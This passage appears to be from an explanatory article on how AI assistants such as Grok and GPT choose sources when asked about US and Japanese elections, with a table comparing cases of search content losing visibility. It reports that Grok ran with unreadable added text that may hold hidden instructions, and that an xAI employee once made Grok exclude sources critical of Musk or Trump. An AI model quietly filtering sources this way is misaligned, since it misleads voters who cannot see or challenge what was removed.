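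Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT's results relied heavily on Wikipedia and on three sources that have content deals with OpenAI: the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT also searched for the Democrats more often than for their Republican opponents, and sometimes did not search for the Republicans at all.

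Parikh later repeated 30 of the races with search switched off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, so most of its lean evidently came from the model and not from its sources. Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that Grok's searches determined its choices. The searches clearly mattered, but Grok's refusals don't show that the model has no lean. Giving Grok the pages that GPT had found, and vice versa, would better separate the effect of the model from that of its sources.

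Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens of text that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't read. Parikh called these potentially "hidden instructions". They might include a rule about sources, or just directions for using the search tool. SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, didn't respond to TechCrunch in time. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and that ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote.

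A larger study found a different pattern. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models an open question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days up to the election, and collected 15,750 answers. Grok used the New York Times more than any other news outlet, which is hard to reconcile with a secret rule against the mainstream media, at least for this kind of question. Most pairs of models shared fewer than a tenth of their sources, even on the same question and the same day. The earlier study's prompt demanded a recommendation, while this one let the model decide what a voter needed. Neither study found a source that Grok could not use.

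Research on a Japanese election suggests that sources can drop out of an AI assistant's searches, with political consequences, even if no AI company has a rule against them. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI invented voter profiles and asked which of 11 parties each voter should support, in 36,300 trials. Stanford APARC, a research centre on Asia, warns in its summary of the work that news organisations that restrict access for copyright reasons may be giving partisan sources influence over AI answers. Newspapers are entitled to protect their work, but if an assistant can read party websites and not the newspapers that scrutinise them, it has to tell the voter that its sources are mostly the parties themselves.

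### The cases compared

| Case | What lost visibility, and where | Who decided, and the reason given | Were users told? | Could anyone challenge it? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2017 | Pages judged low-quality, in ranking | Google, to reduce fake news | In general terms | No formal route for ranking | The socialist site kept alleging censorship, without proof of intent |
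| RT and Sputnik, 2022 | Both outlets, in EU search results | The EU, to counter war propaganda | Yes, in a published law | Yes, in court | RT France lost |
| DuckDuckGo, 2022 | Unnamed sites, in ranking | DuckDuckGo, to reduce Russian disinformation | Yes, but without a list | No published appeal | Users protested, and a later policy gave narrower grounds |
| Baidu and Bing in China | Political material, in search results | The companies, under Chinese law | Sometimes, without naming the pages | No realistic appeal | Citizen Lab documented the rules |
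| Right to be forgotten, since 2014 | Links in searches for a person's name | Search engines, regulators and courts, for privacy | By a general notice | Yes for the person, less clearly for the publisher | A 2019 ruling limited its reach outside the EU |
| Grok, February 2025 | Sources critical of Musk or Trump, when Grok used its results | An employee, according to xAI, who thought it would help | No | Only by public complaint | xAI reversed it |
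| Grok, July 2025 | Media viewpoints, which Grok had to presume biased | xAI, which gave no reason at the time | In the published prompt, but not in answers | Only by public complaint | xAI rewrote the prompt several times |
| Grok, October 2026 | No exclusion established | Unknown | Users can't read the extra text | No known route | SpaceXAI had not explained the text when TechCrunch reported |
| Japanese news outlets | Articles closed to AI crawlers | The publishers, over copyright | Not necessarily | An AI company can negotiate access | Researchers recommended negotiated access |
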